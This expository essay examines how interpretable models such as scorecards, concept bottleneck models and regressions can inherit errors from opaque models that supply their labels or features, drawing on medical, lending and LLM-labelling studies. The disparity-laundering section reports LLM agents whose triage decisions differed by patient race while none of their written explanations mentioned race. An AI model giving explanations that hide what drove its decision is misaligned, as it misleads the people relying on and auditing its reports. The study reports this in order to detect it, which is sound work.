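*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a readable model exposing a dangerous pattern. A project in the 1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The program was trained on the same kind of data as the networks and was not a copy of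 them.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

The project rejected the neural networks because they had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk, and perhaps other patterns that nobody had noticed. Nobody seems to have confirmed this by making a transparent copy of a network. Caruana (2017) said in a talk only that the network "probably" learned the asthma pattern. The project chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the model's weight for asthma.

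Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s project had not recognised those two patterns.

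By the definitions used here, the asthma rule is not an inherited assumption, because outcome labels support it. If someone had trained a transparent copy of the neural network and a twin on the recorded deaths, both would have shown a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and the difference between the two models' estimates would have been close to zero. Whether the rule is a mistake depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

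### What an auditor needs

An auditor can expose an error by comparing the transparent copy with a twin trained on actual outcomes. This requires outcome labels, the inputs behind the error, and an interpretable model flexible enough to represent it. A lender that publishes only the finished points table has done the distillation step of Distill-and-Compare, but its readers cannot make the comparison without outcome data.

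Developers often turn to a teacher because they have too few outcomes, as FICO did with its home equity loans. At that portfolio's default rate of 0.2%, a lender with 10,000 loans split evenly between two districts could measure the difference in their default rates only to within about 0.18 percentage points either way, nearly as much as the average rate. If the teacher predicted default rates of 0.25% for northern borrowers and 0.15% for others, the lender could not use the twin to confirm or refute that difference. Distillation is therefore hardest to audit when outcomes are scarce, which is also when developers have the most reason to use it. The lender could wait for more defaults, but it would be using the table in the meantime.

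Tan and colleagues point out that the reoffending data may also reflect past discrimination against Black Americans. If so, the twin learns an exaggerated risk for them, and the gap between copy and twin understates the error in the score.

An outcome can also be the wrong thing to predict. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), which proposes auditing models in small groups identified from outcomes, recounts how a commercial score selected patients for extra care. The score predicted medical costs, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If an auditor had trained the twin on costs, it might have differed little from the copy. Training the score on a measure of health rather than costs reduced the gap between the groups.

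## What if the opaque model supplies the features?

A scorecard trained on real repayment records can still depend on an opaque model if that model produced one of its columns. The lender's fifth question, for example, uses a language model's rating of how realistic the repayment plan is. A teacher's errors change the weights when it supplies the labels, but when it supplies only a feature, the weights are set by recorded outcomes. Each weight then fits whatever its column contains, which may not be what the heading says. The lender also has to keep using the opaque model, because every new application needs a rating.

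Suppose the language model gives a plan one star for being realistic and, without anyone intending it, a second star for fluent writing. Half of all applicants earn each star, and earning one is unrelated to earning the other. The true default risk is 0.20 for fluent writers and 0.30 for everyone else, however realistic their plans are. A linear regression of default on the number of stars then has the weight

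Cov(stars, risk) / Var(stars) = −0.025 / 0.5 = −0.05

The table therefore lowers the predicted risk by five percentage points for each "realism" star, although realism has no effect. More outcome data would only confirm this figure, because the stars do predict default. An auditor who trained a second interpretable model on outcomes, as in Distill-and-Compare, would get the same table. To find the mistake, somebody has to read a sample of the plans and rate them by hand.

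### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on such columns concerns images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes models with two parts. A neural network g, the concept extractor, scores an image x on a list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings". A final layer f predicts the label from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). The final layer is usually linear, which gives each concept a readable weight. The extractor remains opaque and runs on every new image.

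The design also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, she can change that one score, and the final layer recalculates the severity of the arthritis. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

The experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Even without corrections, the bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the X-rays, its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 on a four-level severity scale, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck version misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

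Neither final layer was a short rule, however. The X-ray layer was a small neural network, and the linear layer for birds had 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. The bird concepts also came only partly from people. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". An extractor trained on such labels learns both what a photograph shows and what is typical of the species.

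### Information hidden in a concept's score

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the final layer learns from the human concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished extractor. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the extractor can adjust its scores to improve the final prediction.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested whether the scores contain only the information their names suggest. They trained X-ray models with a single concept each and compared them with a model given the radiologists' own value for that concept.

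| Model | Typical error with one concept | With all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than the true value of that concept allows. Its single score must have contained other information about the arthritis, which researchers call leakage. Leakage is possible because a radiologist grades bone spurs in whole numbers while the extractor produces decimals. The extractor might give 1.9 to one knee and 2.1 to another, and the final layer could use the difference as a sign of a narrow joint. A person would read both scores as grade 2 bone spurs. A radiologist who corrected 2.1 to 2 would unknowingly erase the signal about the joint.

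Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only version that works as intended, since its final layer never learns to decode the extractor's scores. But that layer's weights don't show how accurate the scores are. The independent model uses the same final layer as the model in the last row, but its scores come from the extractor instead of the radiologists. This raises the squared error from about 0.03 to 0.19, so most of the model's error comes from the opaque extractor.

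### Concept labels without experts

Experts rarely have time to label ten concepts on 36,000 images, so many developers now use a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues divide the process into three steps in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

1. The vision-language model labels the training images. Some methods use CLIP, which converts images and phrases into embeddings and measures how similar an image is to a phrase such as "black wing". Others ask a model whether the concept is present.
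2. The developer trains an extractor to reproduce those scores or labels. This is distillation, with a concept instead of the outcome as the label. Some methods skip it and use the CLIP scores directly.
3. The developer fits a linear final layer to the real task labels, usually with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

A language model often writes the list of concepts too. Lists for the bird photographs have included "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", which have nothing to do with birds. Debole and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every method the human list, so they could measure the labelling alone.

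They compared three published methods. LaBo applies the final layer directly to CLIP scores, LF-CBM trains an extractor on CLIP scores, and VLG-CBM trains one on yes-or-no labels from the object detector Grounding DINO. They also tested a simple method of their own, which asks LLaVA, a small model that can discuss images, a question about each concept. The comparison also included a standard model trained on human labels. The tasks were finding a red pill-shaped object in artificial scenes (42 concepts), predicting a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph (39 concepts) and identifying bird species (112 concepts).

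The machine labels varied widely in quality. Precision is roughly the share of a model's labels that were right, and recall is roughly the share of the human labels it found. On birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On the artificial scenes, CLIP reached 32% precision and 30% recall, and LLaVA reached 13% on both. Debole and colleagues suspect these scores were low because the scenes look too different from the images the models were trained on.

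#### Measuring leakage

Their leakage measure is based on the idea that concepts unrelated to the label should not predict it. They use the human annotations to order the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then train one classifier on the human annotations of the first concept and another on the model's scores for it, and compare how well the two classifiers predict the label. They repeat this with the first two concepts, then the first three, and so on.

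Suppose a lender has three concepts for loan applications: "names a supplier", "gives dates" and "has a realistic plan". The classifiers predict whether a borrower will default. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Concepts used | F1 from human values | F1 from model scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| First two | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
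| All three | 0.85 | 0.80 | counts as 0 |

The average gap is 0.20. The human values reach 0.65 on average, so the largest possible average gap is 0.35, and the leakage is 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57. Leakage would be 0 if the model's scores never predicted default better than the human values do, and 1 if the scores predicted it perfectly from the first concept on.

#### Good labels from poor concepts

| Task | Method | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
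|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Celebrity faces | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
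| Birds | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The concept AUCs are useful only for comparison with one another. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports 0.72 for LaBo on the artificial scenes instead of 0.31, so 0.5 does not seem to mean guessing in this table.

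The main finding is that accurate label predictions are poor evidence of good concepts. On the faces, every method predicted gender almost perfectly, while the concept AUC ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. On the birds, LF-CBM identified species better than VLG-CBM did, even though its concepts were far worse. Most papers on these methods report only label accuracy, which would lead a developer to choose the model with less meaningful concepts.

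Human labels also did better than machine labels on two further measures in all three tasks. The first, disentanglement, is 1 if each learned concept carries information about only one true concept. It was 0.74 to 0.99 with human labels and 0.18 to 0.60 with machine labels. Debole and colleagues also measured whether the learned concepts were related to one another in ways the true concepts are not, as when a model predicts a beard from a bald head. This score, where 0 is best, was 0.08 to 0.13 with human labels and 0.10 to 0.20 with machine labels.

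Human labels did not prevent leakage, though, and on the birds they produced more of it than any machine method did. Low leakage can also mean that the scores contain little information at all, as with LaBo on the birds. LLaVA's extreme figure on the faces may be due to the prompt, which stated the image's class before asking about the concept. If the prompt said that the image showed a man, LLaVA could answer a question about lipstick without using the image.

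These labelling models are also old or small, and Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to do better at a higher cost. Better labels would improve the concept scores, but label accuracy would still not test those scores.

### Roman law and random strings

A model can even predict well from meaningless or irrelevant concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts for a set of everyday images with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from an article on Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases.

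Many recent concept extractors are linear. Suppose an image's embedding consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and only *a* matters for the label. The extractor computes one concept as *a* + *b* and another as *a* − *b*. A final layer that gives each concept a weight of one half recovers *a* exactly, whether the concepts are called "striped" and "furry" or "record" and "jurisprudentes". Two linear steps combine into one, so the model is equivalent to a regression on the embedding.

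Analysts sometimes openly fit linear regressions on an opaque model's features. The weights are readable but the features have no names, so readers are unlikely to mistake the regression for an explanation. A linear bottleneck can be the same regression with named features, which makes it more misleading to a reader who believes the names.

Tapli and colleagues inserted a simple nonlinear step into the extractor. Accuracy then fell by about 25 percentage points with irrelevant concepts, so the choice of concepts mattered again. Accuracy with relevant concepts also fell, to 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a regression on the embeddings. Training the final layer partly on that regression's predictions raised accuracy with relevant concepts to 85.5%, but it also meant that the opaque embedding model shaped the labels as well as the features. Tapli and colleagues say that such models still need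 checking for leakage.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more direct way to expose bad concepts. They used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square. Each of the 36 classes is a combination of shape, colour and texture, so the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. They applied this rule to the model's concepts and compared the result with that of a fitted final layer.

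| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy of fitted layer | Accuracy of correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fitted layers had learned to decode whatever the columns contained. With Grounding DINO's labels, someone who trusted the concept names and applied the right rule would have scored barely above the 2.8% that guessing gives. Its 85% accuracy on concepts is misleading, presumably because each object has only three of the listed properties, so an extractor that marks nearly everything as absent is usually right.

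The first row shows that wrong labels do not always produce wrong concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of extractor, labelling errors do no harm if they are uncorrelated with the features the extractor uses. In symbols, for every concept k and feature j,

E[(machine label − true label)ₖ × featureⱼ] = 0

With squared loss and a linear extractor, this is the earlier condition Pb = 0, under which a student inherits none of its teacher's error. Random mistakes average out, but if the opaque model labels every stretch of water as containing a boat, the extractor learns to treat water as a boat.

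They propose measuring this correlation to compare labelling models. But on their own data, it ranks Grounding DINO slightly ahead of the other two (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although the correct rule almost always failed on Grounding DINO's concepts. The measurement also requires true concept labels, which developers use these models to avoid collecting.

### Repair with a few hundred human labels

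Developers may need fewer human labels than they expect. Debole and colleagues (2026) combine a vision-language model's embeddings with human annotations of 340 images. They use a Gaussian process to extend those annotations to other images with similar embeddings. This statistical method predicts a value from nearby examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so people can label the most uncertain concepts next.

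| Task | Share of training images annotated | Best machine-labelled method | Standard model, same share | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

The figures are F1 scores for the concepts, and the ranges cover two kinds of embedding. The new method's confidence in its concepts was also far more accurate, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled methods. But a standard model with human labels for every image had the highest F1 scores on the artificial scenes and the faces, at 0.99 and 0.77.

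This is a good answer to the complaint that machine-made concepts are inaccurate, but only a partial one to the complaint about leakage, which the paper does not measure. On the bird images, the new method identified species with an F1 of up to 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the standard model with human labels for every image. Better embeddings or extra information in the concept scores could explain the difference. The vision-language model also has to run for every new image.

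Two other proposals from 2026 move the human-readable part elsewhere. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis et al. (2026) extract concepts from an opaque model's internal features and use a multimodal language model to name them. The concepts are therefore more likely to be ones the original model uses, but the names a reader sees still come from an opaque model.

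*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences instead of scores. A model writes several captions for each image, a program removes the names of classes and broader categories, and a second model predicts the class from the text alone. Cagliyan and colleagues call this leakage-free by construction, since text has no decimals that could carry a hidden signal. But a captioning model that recognises a species could describe its typical plumage instead of the bird in the picture, and removing the species name would not correct the description.

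The test of human correction added one phrase typical of the right class to each caption, for the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on three datasets. This shows that the phrases influence the prediction, but not that a person checking the captions would improve accuracy as much, because choosing the phrase required knowing the right class. The classifier that takes the captions as input is also a neural network, so a person can read the captions but not the rule that turns them into a prediction.

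### When a model fills in the blanks

A scorecard can contain model-made features even if nobody meant to create them. One source is imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates.

Suppose the lender's table gives 15 points for an income of at least £30,000 and none for less. Of the applicants who answer the income question, 40% of northerners and 70% of others reach that level. When applicants leave the question blank, the lender uses a model to fill in the likelier bracket. Among these applicants, the model puts all northerners below £30,000 and all others at £30,000 or more.

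If the applicants who left the question blank earn as much as their neighbours who answered, the northerners among them would average 6 points on their true incomes and the others 10.5. With the imputed incomes, the northerners get 0 and the others get 15. Imputation therefore widens the gap from 4.5 points to 15, even though the table does not include district. Four in ten of these northerners lose 15 points they should have had, and three in ten of the others gain 15 they should not have.

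A developer could easily approve this model. If the two groups are equally large, it is right for 65% of the blanks, whereas putting everyone in the higher bracket would be right for 55%. The lender also cannot use the known incomes to test whether people who leave the question blank earn as much as their neighbours. If people with irregular pay are more likely to skip the question, the imputed incomes will be too high.

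Imputation also changes the scores of people who did answer. Suppose 20% of applicants below £30,000 default and 10% of those above, but imputation puts so many people in the wrong bracket that the rates among imputed records are 16% and 13%. The more blanks the training data contain, the weaker the link between income and default appears, and the fewer points a regression will give for income.

The simplest readable alternative is a separate row for "not stated", with points based on how often those applicants default. In this example their default rate is 14.5%, so they would get about 8 points in either district. Anyone can see the row and dispute it. But a low earner would gain 8 points by leaving the question blank, and if many did so, the points would soon no longer match the group's default rate. If one group leaves the question blank much more often than others, the row could also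 disadvantage that group, though the table would show where.

Another option is to keep the imputed income and add a yes-or-no feature that records whether the income was missing. This can correct an average error in the imputed values. It would not help the northerners here, because it adds the same number of points to everyone who left the question blank, so the 15-point gap between the districts remains.

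### Removing race after the ratings

The lender might try to make its realism rating fair by leaving race and district out of the table. A study of emergency medicine suggests why that could fail. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in the word for the patient's race. Five copies of a language model, which they call agents, assessed each version. Each agent returned six values: an urgency level from 1 to 5 and decisions about tests, scans, admission, pain relief and mental-health referral. The agents received one another's values in two rounds of discussion, and a final call to the model combined the values into one decision.

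Wang and colleagues repeated this with five open models and four arrangements of who could see whose answers, running each combination three times. They also recorded the median of the five agents' answers before any discussion. Anyone can compute a median, so this comes close to a readable model with opaque features. Replacing "White" with "Black" changed the median urgency in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 462 of the 574 changes, the Black patient got the more urgent rating.

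The final decisions differed by race in the same direction in all 20 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.07 of an urgency level. Wang and colleagues then removed race from the final step's case description but kept the agents' values, which already reflected race because the agents had seen it. No gap changed by more than about 0.02, and the average stayed at 0.044, equivalent to one patient in 23 moving up a level.

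The agents' written explanations did not reveal the problem either. In a further test with two of the models, the agents explained their answers. The final urgency differed between the Black and White versions of the same patient in 62 of 720 comparisons, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering because each decision looks defensible until someone compares it with the decision for the other version.

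Removing race before the first agent saw the case did eliminate the gap, because it made the versions identical, and accuracy stayed about the same. A real record may still contain other clues to race. The lender could test its realism rating in a similar way, by changing only the district named in an application and checking whether the rating changes. It wouldn't have to wait for any loan to be repaid.

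The gaps in the study are small but consistent across models, and Wang and colleagues present them as descriptive estimates. The 120 cases come from one source, and each team consisted of copies of the same model. Wang and colleagues point out that more urgent care for Black patients, which could look like a benefit, uses up emergency capacity and exposes patients to unnecessary tests. The final step used a language model instead of a scorecard. A scorecard fitted to outcomes might give the agents' numbers less weight, but with only those numbers as inputs, it could not separate the effect of the word giving the patient's race from the medical judgement.

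## What happens when an opaque model writes the labels or the records?

Many researchers now fit small, fully readable regressions to labels that a language model wrote. They usually want to learn from a coefficient whether something is more common in one group than in another, rather than to make predictions. Everyone can see the formula, but the coefficient may reflect the language model's labelling tendencies as well as the texts. When a generative model writes whole records, a coefficient can also be roughly right but have a margin of error that is far too small.

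### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its loan officers call northern applicants unreliable more often than they do other applicants. It has the officers' notes on 10,000 applicants from the north and 10,000 from elsewhere. A language model labels each note 1 if the note calls the applicant unreliable and 0 if not, and the lender regresses the label on district. The constant is the share of 1s outside the north, and the coefficient is the northern share minus that share.

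Officers in each district actually call the applicant unreliable in 20% of their notes, so the coefficient should be zero. The language model correctly flags 90% of those notes in every district. But northern officers write more bluntly, and the model wrongly flags 15% of their harmless notes, compared with 5% elsewhere.

| Share of notes | North | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Really call the applicant unreliable | 20% | 20% |
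| Correctly flagged | 18% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged | 12% | 4% |
| Flagged in total | 30% | 22% |

The lender finds a gap of 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, even though the language model labelled 90% of the notes correctly. Labelling more notes would shrink the margin of error but leave the gap unchanged.

A linear regression on the labels picks up the labelling error e (the label minus the truth) in the same way as a student picks up its teacher's error. Its coefficients are unbiased if

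E[e | X = x] = 0 for every value x of the predictors

With two groups, this condition is also necessary, because a nonzero average error in either group changes the constant or the coefficient. Here the average errors are +10 and +2 points. If both were +2, only the constant would be wrong.

Average errors can differ between groups even when error rates are equal. Suppose the true shares were 30% in the north and 20% elsewhere, and in both places the model caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The lender would find a gap of 10 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.5 points instead of 10. Error rates that are the same in both groups shrink a real difference but do not create or reverse one.

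Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated both kinds of error with 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1. One annotator flipped 15% of the labels at random, which produced an estimate of 0.62. This annotator was the least accurate of the three, but its estimate was the closest to the true value. A second was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among the rest, which produced an estimate of 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate, but the side effects it missed were mainly among untreated patients, which produced an estimate of 1.43.

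### Models with similar scores and different labels

Researchers often choose a labelling model by its score on standard tests. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that got more than 60% right, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they overstate how much the models' knowledge differs. Those disagreements still matter to someone who uses the labels, because different wrong labels produce different datasets.

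Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the original human labellers. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. When trained graders scored the children's essays, the programme's effect was 0.44. With the models' scores, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight estimates were positive and statistically significant, so the choice of model would not have changed the conclusion that the programme worked.

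Random noise in the scores might explain why all eight effects fell below 0.44, but the differences between models don't fit that explanation well. If the effects are in standard deviations, noise widens the spread of the scores and makes any effect look smaller, so the scores that agreed best with the human graders' should show the largest effect. GPT-oss-120B's scores agreed best, with a correlation of 0.73, but showed a fairly modest effect. The largest effect came from Gemma-3-27B's scores, which had a correlation of 0.65.

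The other study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. With labels from crowdworkers, the difference was about 0.24 in favour of credit. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-2.5-72B reversed the sign. Gemma and GPT-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments. The crowdworkers' labels may also be wrong, since deciding whether a report implicitly credits an official is a matter of judgement. But the models cannot all be right, and a reader could not tell from the fitted regressions which to believe.

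### How often accidental errors change a conclusion

Two reanalysed studies are too few to show how common this is. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression with a constant and one yes-or-no predictor, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level.

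| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about half the time. The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it would be the share of wrong conclusions in a field where half the hypotheses are true.

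Random labels produced far fewer false positives than GPT-4o's labels did. A random labeller's errors don't depend on the groups being compared, so they rarely create a difference between them. GPT-4o's higher rate suggests that its errors often do depend on the group, as in the lender's notes.

Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect sizes were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% came within a tenth of the true value. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. On one task about school essays, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between this risk and how well human annotators agreed.

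The comparison is strict in that a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's counts as an error, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, at close to 70%, but they remained frequent far from it. The comparison is lenient in another way, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest to label.

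The risks in the table applied even to a researcher acting in good faith who picked a single reasonable setup at random. A researcher who tried several models and prompts could have found a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

### The word "you" in newer models

Newer models label texts more accurately than GPT-4o and Llama 3. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested two of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, along with five open models. They used 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already rated for toxicity, and asked whether discussions become more toxic as people reply to replies. The model of interest is a straight line whose slope gives the change in toxicity per level of reply.

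With the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply, but with Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93, largely because Haiku is more likely to label a comment toxic if it contains "you". Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowdworker, judged against the others, the corresponding rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled the recommendation "you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Harmless comments deep in a discussion contain "you" much more often (61% at six or more replies down, compared with 23% at the start of a thread) because people there are usually addressing someone.

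When Yue and Vance rewrote such comments in the third person, two thirds of the false rise disappeared. The false rise grew when they showed Haiku the comment each reply answered. On a 5% sample, they also made each labeller flag as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku then agreed with the crowd more than the open model Gemma did, but Haiku's slope was +0.23, while Gemma's was −0.22 and the crowd's was −0.16. Someone who chose the labeller that agreed best with the crowd would have reported that discussions become more toxic.

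The crowd's ratings are an imperfect standard, since raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, and most comments had only four raters. These limits cast more doubt on the crowd's exact slope than on the evidence against Haiku, because the rewriting experiment shows that changing only the pronouns can change Haiku's labels.

Disagreement between labellers does not always change the result. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used three language models to sort 32,768 machine-written texts by topic. Two of the three pairs of models agreed on only 72% and 75% of the texts, yet the five most common topics were largely the same for all three. A ranking of broad topics can stay much the same despite many scattered disagreements, but even a small error that varies with depth would make a slope of a tenth of a point per level unreliable.

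### Subtracting the error

Adjusting for the labeller's overall error rates, measured with a few human labels, can make a false gap larger. The adjustment works only if the error rates are the same everywhere, and here they are not. In the lender's example, the language model catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others across the two districts combined. The textbook adjustment divides the gap by the difference between those rates, 0.80, to undo the shrinkage. This turns the false gap of 8 points into one of 10. For the same reason, the adjustment raised Haiku's false slope from 0.93 to 2.02 in Yue and Vance's data.

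Prediction-powered inference instead estimates the average error directly and subtracts it. The lender has the model label all N notes from a district, has people label a random sample of n of them, and calculates

corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is the model's label for a note and y is the human label. The first sum covers all the notes and the second covers only the sample. Suppose people label 100 northern notes and find that the model wrongly flagged 12 and missed 2. The second term is then (2 − 12)/100 = −0.10, and the corrected share is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. In a sample of 100 notes from elsewhere, the model wrongly flagged 4 and missed 2, so the share there falls from 0.22 to 0.20 and the gap disappears.

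Design-based supervised learning does the same to individual labels, so that the researcher can put them into an ordinary regression. It replaces each label with

f(xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the note and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the note was in the human sample. With 100 notes from 10,000, π is 0.01. A note that nobody checked keeps the model's label. A checked note that the model wrongly flagged gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99, because it stands in for the 99 notes like it that nobody checked. The values look absurd one at a time, but in the north they average 0.20, the same as the corrected share.

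Neither method needs an accurate labeller or a theory of its mistakes, but the researcher has to know each text's chance of being selected for human labelling, and the human labels have to be right. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for several such corrections, including the R packages ipd and dsl.

### What the correction costs

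Having only 100 human labels per district limits how precise the correction can be. The lender's uncorrected gap was 8 points, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. The corrected gap is correct on average, but its margin is about 8.6 points. If officers really called northerners unreliable 5 points more often, the lender would miss the difference about four times in five. With the 100 human labels alone, the margin would be 11.1 points, so adding the language model's 20,000 labels narrows it about as much as adding 65 human labels per district would.

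The gain depends on how much the labeller's errors vary compared with the true labels. Outside the north, the errors have a variance of 0.06 and the true labels 0.16, so the model helps a good deal. In the north, the errors have a variance of 0.13, and the model hardly helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) suggests keeping the model's probabilities instead of reducing each to a single label, since this choice can affect how much precision the human-assisted estimate gains.

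Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of human sampling and correction. Adding human labels to the model's without a correction left false positives at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference both reduced them substantially. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label the texts the model probably got wrong and adjusts the estimate for that selection, reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave about 10% false positives. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

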